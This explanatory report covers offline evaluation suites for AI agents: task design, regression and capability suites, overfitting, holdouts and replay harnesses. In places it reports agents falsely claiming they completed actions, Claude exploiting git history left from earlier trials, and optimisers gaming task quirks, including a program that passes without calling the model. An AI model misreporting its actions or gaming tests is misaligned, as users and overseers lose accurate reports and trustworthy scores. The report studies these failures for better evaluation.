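# Offline evaluation suites for AI agents: catching regressions, and their limits for individual runs

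## What an agent consists of and what an offline suite tests

An offline evaluation suite is a fixed set of tasks that a team runs and scores before releasing a new version of an AI agent. An agent is a language model together with the instructions, tools, memory and control logic that let it carry out work, such as changing a flight booking or repairing a program, rather than only answer in text. Teams revise these parts often, and a revision that improves one behaviour can break another. This is called a regression, and the main use of an offline suite is to catch regressions before customers encounter them.

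Large companies run such suites many times a day. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) describes an analytics agent at Meta with tens of thousands of monthly users. The paper's data cover 574 runs of the agent's 519-question benchmark over 52 days, or about eleven a day. Each full run takes around three hours.

### The loop and the five parts that teams change

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the core loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most other agents work in much the same way. A program assembles a prompt from the instructions, the tool definitions and the conversation so far, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a message with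 no tool request. A single user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The running example is an invented support agent for an online shop. It has three tools: `look_up_order` reads an order from the shop's database, `verify_identity` checks a customer's details against the account, and `issue_refund` records a refund in the database and sends the money. Its instructions include the shop's refund policy. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the model reads the message, requests `look_up_order`, reads the result, and continues until it writes a closing reply.

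A team that changes such an agent changes one or more of its components. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an agent as a tuple $A = (\pi, \mathcal{T}, \mu, \omega)$, where $\pi$ is the prompt, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tools, $\mu$ is the language model with its version and sampling settings, and $\omega$ is the orchestration, meaning the program logic around the model. Agents that hold long conversations or remember their users need a fifth entry, the memory policy, meaning the rules for what the agent stores, retrieves, summarises and deletes. The exact combination of all five is the agent configuration.

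A short addition to the prompt can make an agent perform worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line the company added to make its coding agent less wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100 words. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance.

Tools can change even if the team that built the agent does nothing, because other companies often maintain them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) catalogues the changes across versions of 515 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. These changes include reworded descriptions, new tools, and parameters that switch between optional and required. If `issue_refund` began to require a reason code, every call without one would fail.

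Swapping an agent's model can break the output format that other software expects. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial that ran the same prompts on different versions of Anthropic's Claude. Some versions returned errors on tasks that called for JSON, a structured data format, and others changed the type of exception in the code they wrote. One SQL function passed all its tests one day and failed one of them the next, although the model name hadn't changed. The provider may have made an unannounced change, but two runs can't distinguish that from ordinary variation.

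A faulty memory policy is harder to spot because each reply may look reasonable on its own. Bolin explains that once a conversation passes a size limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. If the support agent did the same and the summary lost the result of the identity check, the agent might ask the customer for a postcode twice, or pay out to someone who had failed the check. Anthropic had a related fault in Claude Code. A change meant to clear old reasoning once, after an idle hour, kept clearing it every turn, and users complained that the agent was forgetful and repetitive.

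Orchestration covers routing between steps, sub-agents, retries, limits and effort settings. For example, Anthropic lowered its agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times. Users found the agent less intelligent, and the company reversed the change about a month later.

These parts also interact. According to Anthropic, the word limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing the altered line alone might well have missed the problem. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, compare testing a model to testing an engine on a bench, and testing an agent to driving the whole car under various conditions. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) accordingly recommends retesting after any change to the agent's prompt, tools, model or knowledge base.

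### One task, from reset to score

The shop's suite contains 200 tasks. A *task* is one test case, with a starting state, an input and success criteria. In the kettle task, the starting state is a copy of the shop's database. It shows that order 5521, a $42 kettle, reached a customer named Dana Ruiz nine days ago, and its refunds table is empty. The input is Dana's complaint. A second language model plays Dana so that she can answer questions as a real customer would. It has her postcode and is told to give it only if asked. To succeed, the agent must create exactly one refund of $42 against order 5521, update the order's status to match, and change nothing else in the database. It must also complete the identity check before issuing the refund and state the amount in its closing reply.

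The *evaluation harness* is the software that sets up tasks, runs them, records what happens and applies the scoring. It first restores the database to its starting state, removing anything left by an earlier attempt, then starts the agent in the configuration under test and delivers the complaint. The model requests `look_up_order` for order 5521, and the result shows that the kettle arrived nine days ago, within the shop's 30-day limit. The model requests and receives the postcode, then calls `verify_identity`, which returns a confirmation. It calls `issue_refund` with the order number and the amount, and the tool writes a row to the refunds table. The agent replies that $42 is on its way, and the conversation ends.

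That single attempt is a *trial*. The *trajectory* is the full record of the trial, including messages, tool calls, tool results and any recorded reasoning. The *outcome* is the state of the environment at the end, here the contents of the database.

A *scorer* is the code, model or person that turns a trajectory or an outcome into a score. The kettle task has three scorers, all short scripts. One compares the final database with the expected one, one searches the trajectory for a successful `verify_identity` before `issue_refund`, and one looks for the amount in the closing reply. The trial scores 1 if all three checks succeed and 0 otherwise. A team that also cared about tone could add an *LLM judge*, which is a language model used as a scorer.

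The kettle task borrows its design from the customer-service tests of Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*. Their score for a trial is a product,

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database matches the goal state and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required facts. They word each task so that only one final database can be correct, which lets a script do the comparison however the conversation went. The price is a blind spot that Yao and colleagues point out themselves: an agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation breaks the policy and can still score 1. The check on `verify_identity` in the kettle task closes a gap of that sort by looking at the trajectory too. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* has a sample refund task along the same lines, which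 requires an identity check, a resolved ticket and a processed refund, caps the refund at $100 and the conversation at ten turns, and adds an LLM judge for empathy and clarity.

An *evaluation suite* is a collection of such tasks, and its headline figure is usually the pass rate. With one trial per task and a score $y_i$ of 0 or 1 on task $i$, the pass rate over $N$ tasks is

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i .$$

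With 200 tasks, each is worth half a percentage point. Teams often run several trials per task, because identical runs can differ.

Sources use different terms. Anthropic calls a scorer a "grader" and a trajectory a "transcript", while Bhardwaj calls them an "evaluator" and a "trace". In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and was still inviting suggestions for terms that the field should standardise.

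### The message and the database

Suppose the agent in the kettle trial had still closed with "your refund has been issued" when `issue_refund` had returned an error or the model had never called it. A scorer that checked only the closing message would pass the trial, but one that counted rows in the refunds table would fail it. Anthropic makes the same distinction between what an agent says and the outcome with a flight-booking agent, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

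Agents commonly fail this way. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 trajectories from a successor of τ-bench, produced by models from eight families, and found 1,730 failures. In 616 of these (36% of failures and about 6% of all runs), the agent's last message claimed that an action had been completed when it had not. Such false claims made up close to half of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently. This is weak evidence that the customer's checks explain the difference, because telecom was the only domain of its kind and supplied just 15 cases. Advani labelled the messages by matching phrases such as "has been" plus a verb, and human readers agreed with the labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

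The models in that study date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones do better but still have the problem. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave models requests such as "remind me tomorrow" and counted replies that reported or promised an action when the model had done nothing to carry it out. With no tools available and no description of the agent's limits, four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of responses and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in 4.4%. When a suitable tool was available, every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol, still sometimes promised the action without calling the tool. Outside the laboratory, *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted 679 user-reported cases, 10.3% of its total, in which an agent gave a false account of its own actions. People post about failures far more than about successes, so this figure is a poor guide to how often it happens per run.

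### Offline and online evaluation

Offline evaluation takes place before release, on prepared tasks that put no real customer or live record at risk. Online evaluation observes the agent with real users, through production monitoring, user feedback or A/B tests, which send part of the traffic to a new version and compare the results. The boundary between the two varies by source. Mohammadi and colleagues class reactive simulations as online, but this report counts the kettle task, in which Dana is simulated, as offline because nobody outside the team can lose money by it.

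Offline tests are easier to grade than production runs because the author of a task knows the right answer. The author of the kettle task, for example, put the order into the database. In production, nobody has recorded in advance whether a given customer deserves a refund. Anthropic lists this lack of ground truth for grading as a weakness of production monitoring, along with the fact that problems reach users first. Offline tests can also run on every code change. However, they create false confidence if the tasks do not resemble real use, and they detect nothing between runs, when a provider may update the model without warning. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises teams to pin the model version where they can, rerun the suite after every update, however minor, and keep watching production metrics.

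### Regression suites and capability suites

The pass rate a team wants from a suite depends on the suite's purpose. A regression suite holds tasks that the agent already handles, so its pass rate should be near 100%. A capability suite holds tasks that the agent often fails, and Anthropic recommends that it start at a low pass rate so that the team has something to improve. Keeping the two separate helps a team decide which failures to investigate. A single failure is worth investigating if the task has passed for months, but usually not if it passes only four times in ten. If the two suites were averaged together, gains on hard tasks could also hide losses on easy ones. Descript, a maker of video-editing software, regularly runs two separate suites for its agent, one to measure quality and one to catch regressions.

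Tasks move from the capability suite to the regression suite as the agent improves. For example, the shop's agent at first handles refunds on orders paid for partly with a gift card correctly in only three trials out of ten, usually because it sends the whole sum to the credit card. This task starts in the capability suite. After the team rewrites the policy text and clarifies the description of `issue_refund`, the task passes in ten trials out of ten, version after version. The team can learn almost nothing more about progress from it, but a failure would now be informative, so they add it to the 200 tasks in the regression suite. Anthropic describes this as a change from asking "Can we do this at all?" to asking "Can we still do this reliably?", but gives no numerical threshold for the move. Moving tasks too early causes false alarms, since a task that passes nine times in ten fails regularly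 even when nothing has changed.

Bhardwaj puts the idea of a regression into a formula. If $p_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the old configuration passes and $p_{\text{new}}$ the probability for the new one, a regression has occurred when

$$p_{\text{new}} < p_{\text{base}} - \delta ,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest drop that the team is willing to tolerate. Both probabilities describe many runs. So the shop has one question that its 200 tasks can address directly: did the change make the agent worse on average? Dana, with a cracked kettle and one conversation, has another. What does a good average imply about a single production run, given that a passing suite guarantees nothing about any particular one?

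## Choosing tasks and keeping them current

What a team can learn from a pass rate depends first on which tasks are in the suite. Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and finds that teams often put off building a suite because they think they need hundreds. A small suite is enough at first because early changes tend to have large effects. If a rewritten prompt raises the agent's true success rate from 50% to 80%, a suite of 40 tasks goes from about 20 passes to about 32, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Later, when the agent succeeds 96% of the time, a fall to 93% means about one more failure in every 40 tasks, and the team needs a bigger or harder suite to notice it.

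### From a failure to a task

The first step is to collect candidate tasks. Anthropic suggests drawing them from the bug tracker, the support queue and the checks developers already run by hand before each release, and prioritizing the failures that hurt users most. The candidates should also include a random sample of production requests, because users don't report ordinary conversations. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends a similar mix for clinical and financial products, in a compact, frozen set that covers the core workflows and every important past failure.

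Next, someone has to turn each candidate into a task with one right answer. Suppose a customer bought the same kettle twice, complained that the second was cracked, and got a refund on the first. The starting database needs both orders, and the simulated customer's instructions need to specify which kettle is cracked. Otherwise the agent can only guess, and its failures will reflect a gap in the task. Anthropic considers a task clear if two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict. As an example of an unclear task, it describes how one in Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks, could ask for a script without naming a file path while the scorer checked only one path.

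Each task also needs a reference solution, a known working answer that passes every scorer. For the two kettles, this could be a short script that makes the correct tool calls. The solution shows that the task is solvable and that the scorers accept a correct result, although answer keys can still be wrong, as a later section describes. When a strong model fails a task in all of many trials, Anthropic first suspects that the task is faulty.

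Carelessly written tasks make a suite's results hard to act on. *Building an internal agent* describes tests that run on every code change at the company Imprint. The results are informative when all the tests pass or all of them fail, but most runs give mixed results, which the article attributes largely to sloppy test prompts and mock tool results. The team therefore treats the results as guidance and doesn't let them block a release. For incidents with a full recording, *Chronicle* (2026) offers a shortcut by replaying the stored results and running new code only at chosen points.

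The team then labels each task by request type, tool, language and source so it can report results by *slice*, a group of related tasks. If all ten gift-card tasks in the shop's suite of 200 break, the overall pass rate falls by only five points, but the gift-card slice's pass rate falls to zero. The source label matters because tasks from different sources support different conclusions, as the next part explains.

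Finally, the team version-controls the task wording, the starting database, the simulated customer's instructions and model, the scorers and the reference solution. A pass rate means little without the version of the suite that produced it. After any edit to the tasks, the team should rerun the old agent configuration on the new suite before comparing it with any other configuration.

### What each source over-represents

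| Source of tasks | Over-represents | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | Severe failures, and customers who complain | Requests that work, and failures that nobody noticed |
| Random production traffic | Common and easy requests | Rare but costly ones |
| Experts | Situations they can foresee, in complete and tidy wording | Vague, contradictory or odd requests |
| Language models (synthetic tasks) | The generator's habits and the current agent's behaviour | Whatever the generator doesn't think of |

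A random sample of traffic gives the fairest picture of ordinary use, but a small sample can miss rare cases. If one conversation in 500 involves a gift card, a random sample of 100 has about an 82% chance of containing none. Experts can write tasks to cover rare cases, but those tasks tend to be neater than real requests. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 94 tasks with seven companies that use agents in their core business. They found that real requests are loosely worded, with unstated constraints and information scattered across documents. Most research benchmarks start from finished work with clear requirements. A team can make its tasks more realistic by using customers' own words, after removing personal details.

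Synthetic tasks take little effort to produce and can vary a known case in hundreds of ways, but their expected answers can be wrong. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) injected faults into past code changes, had language models write regression tests for the faulty code, and accepted the tests without review. For 8.4% to 16.9% of the faults, the generated tests treated the faulty behavior as correct, so fixing the fault later would have made them fail. The study covered ordinary software, but the same thing can happen to an agent if a model is used to record the current version's behavior as correct. The expected refund should come from the shop's written policy, and a person should check it.

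Past incidents are the best source for a regression suite and the worst for estimating how often the agent fails in production. The team chose them because an earlier version failed. A new version's results on them say nothing about the requests that used to work, which are nearly all of them. In symbols,

$$P(\text{new fails}) = P(\text{new fails} \mid \text{old failed})\,P(\text{old failed}) + P(\text{new fails} \mid \text{old passed})\,P(\text{old passed}),$$

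and a suite of incidents bears only on the first conditional probability.

Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations a month and the old version fails in 200 of them. The new version fixes 90% of those, leaving 20 failures. If it also breaks 1% of the 9,800 conversations that used to go well, it adds 98 failures, for a total of 118, which is still better than 200. If it breaks 3%, the total is 314, which is worse. A suite of past incidents would show a 90% pass rate in both cases. Even the 90% is uncertain, because customers report only some failures, mostly the severe ones. Forecasting the real rate requires sampled production traffic, which a later section covers.

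### Cases where the agent should not act

A suite built from incidents also tends to be lopsided. If every task in the shop's suite ends in a refund, an agent that refunds everyone will do well on it. Anthropic faced this problem when it built tests for web search in Claude.ai. A suite that only checked whether the model searched when it should could have produced a model that searches for almost everything. The team therefore included both tasks that needed a search, such as a question about the weather, and tasks that didn't, such as "who founded Apple?". Finding the balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompt and the tests.

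The easiest way to get this balance is to write tasks in pairs that differ in one fact. Dana's kettle was within the 30-day limit, so in the paired task the kettle could have arrived 34 days ago, and the correct outcome would be an unchanged refunds table. Another pair could differ only in whether the customer passes the identity check. Zhou adds requests outside the assistant's job, which it should refuse or redirect, such as a question about treatment put to a tool that should only explain software. To test fairness, Zhou suggests pairs that differ only in the customer's age, gender or ethnicity, where the response should stay the same.

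### How the suite steers the agent

Every task constrains later changes. Once the shop adds the two-kettle incident to its suite, it will reject any later version that refunds the wrong order, even if the developer has never heard of the incident. Over dozens of releases, the suite selects for edits that keep its 200 tasks passing, but it doesn't protect behaviour those tasks don't cover. If none of them are in Spanish, ten edits in a row can each make the agent slightly worse in Spanish and still pass. The shop will probably first learn of the problem from a complaint, which it then turns into a task.

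Passing the new task doesn't prove that the team has fixed the underlying fault. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that revise their own memory, skills or control code after each failure. The agents solved some of the tasks they had failed when they retried them, but they rarely improved on tasks they hadn't seen and sometimes got worse. Extending the experiment to 800 tasks didn't help.

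Wrong diagnosis was part of the reason. In a simulated household, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misidentified the cause in 31% of its reviewed updates. But even when the researchers kept only lessons they had checked by hand, results on unseen tasks ended at or below the starting level in four of five set-ups, because the lessons were too closely tied to the original task. Lessons from successful runs carried over better. These agents had no access to the correct answers or the scorer's verdicts, so an engineer with both should do better. Still, the shop would be wise to write several variants of the two-kettle task, with other products and wording, and to keep a few hidden from whoever writes the fix.

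### Overfitting through repeated use

Each time a team compares versions on the same tasks and keeps the highest scorer, it keeps some luck along with the merit. Take a capability suite of 100 tasks and a prompt whose true pass rate is 80%. The standard error, which measures how far the observed rate typically strays from the true one by chance, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04,$$

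or 4 points. Now let the team try 20 prompts that are all equally good. The largest of 20 independent, normally distributed errors is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the winning prompt will look about 7.5 points better than it is. The team sees roughly 87.5% and ships a prompt that succeeds 80% of the time.

Errors are correlated across real prompts, because a suite that happens to contain hard tasks lowers every prompt's score. If every pair of prompts has errors with correlation $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 halves it, to about 3.7 points.

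Measurements on exam questions suggest a still smaller effect. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two automatic search methods to tune prompts for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. The winning prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. That reference gives nearly equal weight to every prompt on the shortlist, so part of the gap may reflect the best prompt's real advantage over the average one rather than luck. In a fairer comparison, they repeatedly chose the winner on some of the questions and scored it on the others. The result was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when the same questions were used for both. An error of that size matters mainly when the tuned prompt and the default have close scores.

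These figures cover only the choice among finished prompts. A developer who reads the failed trajectories and edits the prompt in response fits it more closely to the tasks, and automatic optimisers do this on a large scale. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined three such optimisers, which rewrite the prompts, tools and control code around a fixed model. In the 21 settings with a significant gain, an average of at least 54% of the gain came from exploiting quirks of the tasks. In the most extreme cases, on simulated household chores, the optimiser produced a program that passed every task it was tuned on without calling the language model. One such program contained a table of where 47 kinds of object usually are.

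The amount of overfitting depended heavily on the tasks. On repairs to real software, Ding and colleagues attributed 0% to 23% of the significant gains to overfitting. Tasks from one template are easier to exploit, which is another reason to be careful with synthetic tasks.

### Hidden tasks, fresh tasks and fewer looks

The standard remedy is a *holdout*, a set of tasks that nobody uses while making changes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that uses one. The system splits the suite once, with the same proportion of passing and failing cases in each part, and freezes the split. The agents that propose changes never see the held-out cases, only the overall pass rate on them.

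On a suite of 100 cases, tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 open cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones. The paper treats the similar gains as good evidence that the improvement generalises, but the gain on the hidden cases amounts to two cases, which ordinary variation between runs could produce. The paper gives little weight to its other holdouts, which have only four to eight cases, and uses no holdout for suites of fewer than 20 cases.

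A small tuning set can also hide differences. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two sets of prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, then differed by 8.34 points on 120 held-out examples. A team with only 40 tasks is probably better off using them all and collecting more than holding out eight.

Holdouts are also weaker if they come from the same source as the open tasks, because they can share the same flaws. In a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems that Ding and colleagues used, 21 of the 35 tuning questions had the same correct option, which said that one of the other answers was right but that a stronger result could be proved. All three optimisers found this pattern. The held-out questions had the same flaw, so one tuned agent's held-out score looked like progress in mathematics, although it scored 53 out of 53 on questions with that option and only 22 out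 of 71 on the rest. Tasks from a different source, such as last month's traffic, would be more likely to expose the shortcut.

A holdout also becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if it returns only a number. In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for ways to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from only 32 of them. After each attempt, the agent received one number, the prediction error on six known models. Over 34 candidate methods, that error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh, hidden model went from 3.90 to 4.00.

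Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that reusing a holdout set can overstate a classifier's accuracy. They generated data in which 10,000 attributes had no relation to the labels, then built a classifier from 500 attributes that happened to correlate with the labels in both the training set and the holdout. Its true accuracy was 50%, but its measured accuracy on the reused holdout was above 63%.

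Their solution, Thresholdout, limits what each query reveals. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the algorithm compares its average on the training set with its average on the holdout. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the analyst gets back the training average and learns only that the holdout roughly agrees. If they differ by more, the analyst gets the holdout average with random noise added, and the algorithm deducts one from a fixed budget of corrections. The holdout can no longer be used once that budget runs out.

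The guarantee requires a holdout whose size grows in proportion to at least

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2},$$

where $m$ is the number of queries, $\tau$ the tolerated error and $\beta$ the accepted chance of exceeding it. For 20 queries, a tolerance of 5 points and a 5% chance of failure, this expression is already about 2,400, and the constants in the proof multiply it many times over. No suite of a few hundred agent tasks comes near that, so a team can borrow the principle but not the guarantee.

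The Ladder (Blum and Hardt, 2015) is easier to adopt. Blum and Hardt designed it for the public rankings of machine-learning competitions. It releases a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. One version sets the margin automatically at $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences between the new entry and the best so far. If a new prompt changes the result of 12 tasks in a holdout of 100, the margin is about 3.5 points. Eight gains and four losses make a net gain of 4 points, so the team sees the new score. If there are seven gains and five losses, the net gain is 2 points, and the team learns only that the prompt was no clear improvement. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic because it doesn't correct for repeated use.

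They also found that reuse is sometimes harmless. When they reran a photo-rating contest with 1,785 valid submissions, they saw little overfitting even under the ordinary scoring rule. They suggest this may be because people who ask only whether an entry clearly beats the last one are already following something like the Ladder. However, that contest scored its public ranking on 3,600 photos, so its scores were much less noisy than scores from a suite of 100 tasks would be.

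The shop could run the holdout once per release candidate, log every run, and report only the overall score. When a developer needs to read a held-out failure, that task moves to the open suite and a new one replaces it. Fresh tasks from conversations that took place after tuning ended are the most dependable remedy, because nobody can have tuned the agent to them.

### Saturation, obsolete tasks and ownership

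A capability suite stops being useful once the agent passes all of it. Anthropic calls this saturation and warns that it can hide real progress, because when only the hardest tasks remain, a large improvement barely raises the score. Qodo, which makes code-review tools, was at first unimpressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo then built new tests with longer tasks.

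*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest achievable score. Scores that cluster well below that ceiling are called stagnation, which can come from noise or from flaws in the benchmark. A team whose last five agent versions all scored around 70% should therefore look for broken tasks before concluding that the agent has reached its limit.

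Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, nearly half were saturated, and older ones were more likely to be. That share depends on a debatable choice in the main analysis, which treats a benchmark of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. When full sizes were used, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category out of five. Benchmarks written by experts took longer to saturate. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 were private. Hiding tasks guards against overfitting, but it can't stop a better agent from solving them.

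Saturated tasks can move to the regression suite, as the gift-card task did. Obsolete ones have to be changed or removed. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, a task that expects a refund on day 20 will fail a correct agent, and a developer in a hurry might wrongly change the agent to pass it. When a policy changes, the team should therefore search for every task that relies on the old rule. It can also remove tasks for discontinued tools and near-duplicates that give one old incident too much weight. It shouldn't remove a task only because the agent has passed it for a year, since that task may be the only thing that still prevents the original failure. The team should record why it retired each task and keep the old version, so that it can still interpret past results.

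This work is often nobody's main job. When Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies with AI products, 70.4% relied on developers to test as a side task, 25.9% had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 63% had low confidence that their model updates improved the product. The survey is small and can't establish that side-task testing or missing criteria cause the low confidence. After trying several arrangements, Anthropic settled on a dedicated team that owns the shared infrastructure, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks and run them. It also encourages product managers, customer-success staff and salespeople to contribute tasks. Zhou, who writes about regulated products, wants different people to design, run and review the tests. In the shop, the head of customer support might own the refund tasks, since that person will hear first when the policy changes.

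## Running the agent in test conditions

Besides tasks, a suite needs something for the agent to act on. The shop can't let the agent send real refunds during 200 test tasks, so the harness has to supply substitutes for the order database, the payment service and the customer. Three kinds of substitute are common, and many suites mix them.

| Substitute | What it holds fixed | What it costs | What it hides |
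|---|---|---|---|
| Live sandbox, reset before each trial | The starting state and the tools' real code | A copy of the system to build and maintain, and computing time for every trial | Outside services that the team can't copy, and production load |
| Recorded responses | The results of one past run | Very little per run, but recordings need storing and refreshing | Anything the past run didn't ask for, and later changes to the service |
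| Simulated tools or users | The rules or instructions behind the simulation | Code to write and check, or model fees for every trial | Whatever the simulation omits or gets wrong |

A sandbox is the best choice where the team owns the software, because the real code responds to whatever the agent does. If a shop's agent issues a refund and then looks up the order again, the order shows the refund. But the shop doesn't own its payment company's software, so it has to record or simulate that software's responses.

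### What simulated tools leave out

*MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, simulates services such as Google Docs from their documentation, because live services change between runs, which would make scores incomparable over time. Its simulated Google Docs supports only 5 of the 40 request types in the real service's batch-update function. An agent that relied on one of the other 35 would fail the test but might do well in production. Only the Google Calendar simulation was matched to records from live accounts.

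Error messages are especially hard to imitate. *MCP-Persona* (2026) checked simulated tools against 50 real interactions with the workplace app Lark, half of which were failures. Simulators written from documentation alone returned generic errors instead of the server's specific codes, so they give an agent little practice recovering from real errors.

A language model can also simulate the tool. In *SynthTools* (2025), a model responded correctly to 151 of 161 calls to tools with known behaviour. Most mismatches concerned the order of checks, such as whether the tool tests the login before or after the parameters. At that rate, if errors were independent, all the responses in a ten-call trial would be correct about 53% of the time. Accuracy might be higher in ordinary use, since the test deliberately included invalid calls. A later section covers OpenAI's forecasts of production behaviour,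 which use simulated tools.

There is no standard way to measure how faithful such substitutes are. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* and find that methods for checking correctness are well established, but there is little research on fidelity.

### When the recording runs out

Recordings are convenient because production runs already generate them. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes rerunning a past investigation with a new model or prompt, giving the agent the recorded tool results, and comparing the conclusions step by step. Doing this for 50 saved investigations shows how often the new version reaches the same verdict as the original, without touching a live system.

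The difficulty appears as soon as the new version behaves differently. Suppose the shop has a recording of Dana's conversation and adds a line to the prompt telling the agent to check for earlier refunds before paying.

1. The recording holds three calls and their results: `look_up_order` for order 5521, `verify_identity`, and `issue_refund` for $42.
2. The new version starts with `look_up_order` for order 5521. The harness finds a match and returns the stored result.
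3. The new version then requests `look_up_order` for Dana's previous order, 5388. The old version never did, so the recording has no result to return.
4. Whether the agent should now pay or pass the case to a person depends on that missing result. The remaining stored results belong to a conversation that is no longer taking place.

A stored result can be out of date even when the call matches. If the new version looks up order 5521 a second time to confirm the refund, it gets the result stored before the refund, which shows no refund.

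The harness can stop and report the mismatch, query a live system, or make up a response. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel-planning agents, makes up responses. Its developers stored a large number of real responses in advance but still found misses unavoidable, because a slightly different search radius or coordinate was enough to cause one. On a miss, the harness retrieves the eight most similar stored calls, and a language model writes a plausible response in the same format. The harness logs each invented response separately so that researchers can later replace it with a real one. Inventing a response is reasonable for a hotel search, where a plausible list is enough, but it would be useless for order 5388, because an invented refund history would decide the result of the task.

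The model can also change between test runs. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, doesn't guarantee exact replay of calls to hosted models, because providers change the models and rerunning a prompt a month later is "a new experiment". It can return stored responses instead, but then the replay tests only the code around the model.

### Cut-point replay

To use *Chronicle*, a developer first marks the agent's *boundaries*, the steps whose results could differ on a rerun: model calls, tool calls and routing choices. During the original run, the software saves the input and output each time the agent passes through a boundary, and numbers the passes in order. In full replay, every boundary returns its stored output. In cut-point replay, some boundaries run live with new code and the rest return their stored output.

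In one of its six recorded failures, an agent was asked to sell about $1,000 of stock. It read the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The fix is a cap inside the order tool. The test replays the model's first response, which contains the mistaken order, then runs the order tool and the model's second call live. It fails without the cap and passes with it. If the harness had also replayed the tool's result, it would have returned the recorded sale whether or not the cap existed.

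For all six failures, the tests failed the faulty code and passed both the fix and harmless edits. Full replay also produced identical results in 20 repetitions. Neither result is surprising, because the same people wrote the failures, the fixes and the tests, and used fixed stand-ins instead of real models.

In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers planted 192 small faults, one at a time, in the corrected tools, and the tests caught 51. Another 110 were impossible to catch from these recordings, because the one recorded input either never reached the altered code or led to the same decision anyway. The other 31 changed details that the tests don't check, such as a status label. No missed fault let the recorded unsafe action through, but each recording exercises only one input, so a recorded $190,000 sale can't show whether the cap works at its exact threshold.

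Cut-point replay can detect some cases of the difficulty with order 5388, but doesn't remove it. If the new version passes a replayed boundary more or fewer times than the old one, the replay stops with an error and the team has to record again. The check misses calls that occur in a different order. Since it matches calls by name and position, it would presumably also miss a changed argument, and the replay would return order 5521 to an agent that had asked for 5388. The six test agents have three steps each, with no loops or retries, so they provide little evidence of how often replay errors would interrupt work on a larger agent.

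The method therefore suits changes to tools and control logic better than changes to prompts or models, since a new prompt can't affect a recorded model response. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* scripts the model's responses, which has a similar limitation but makes tests of the surrounding code fast and repeatable. The shop could run these tests on every code change and keep sandbox trials with a live model for changes that affect the agent's decisions. Any live step that can move money or delete data should still run against a sandbox.

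### Trials that affect each other

A reset between trials has to cover everything the agent can read or write. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the log of changes to a code project) from earlier trials. Leftover data can also lower scores. If a customer's refund from the first trial is still in the database, a careful agent in the second trial will decline to pay it again and fail the test.

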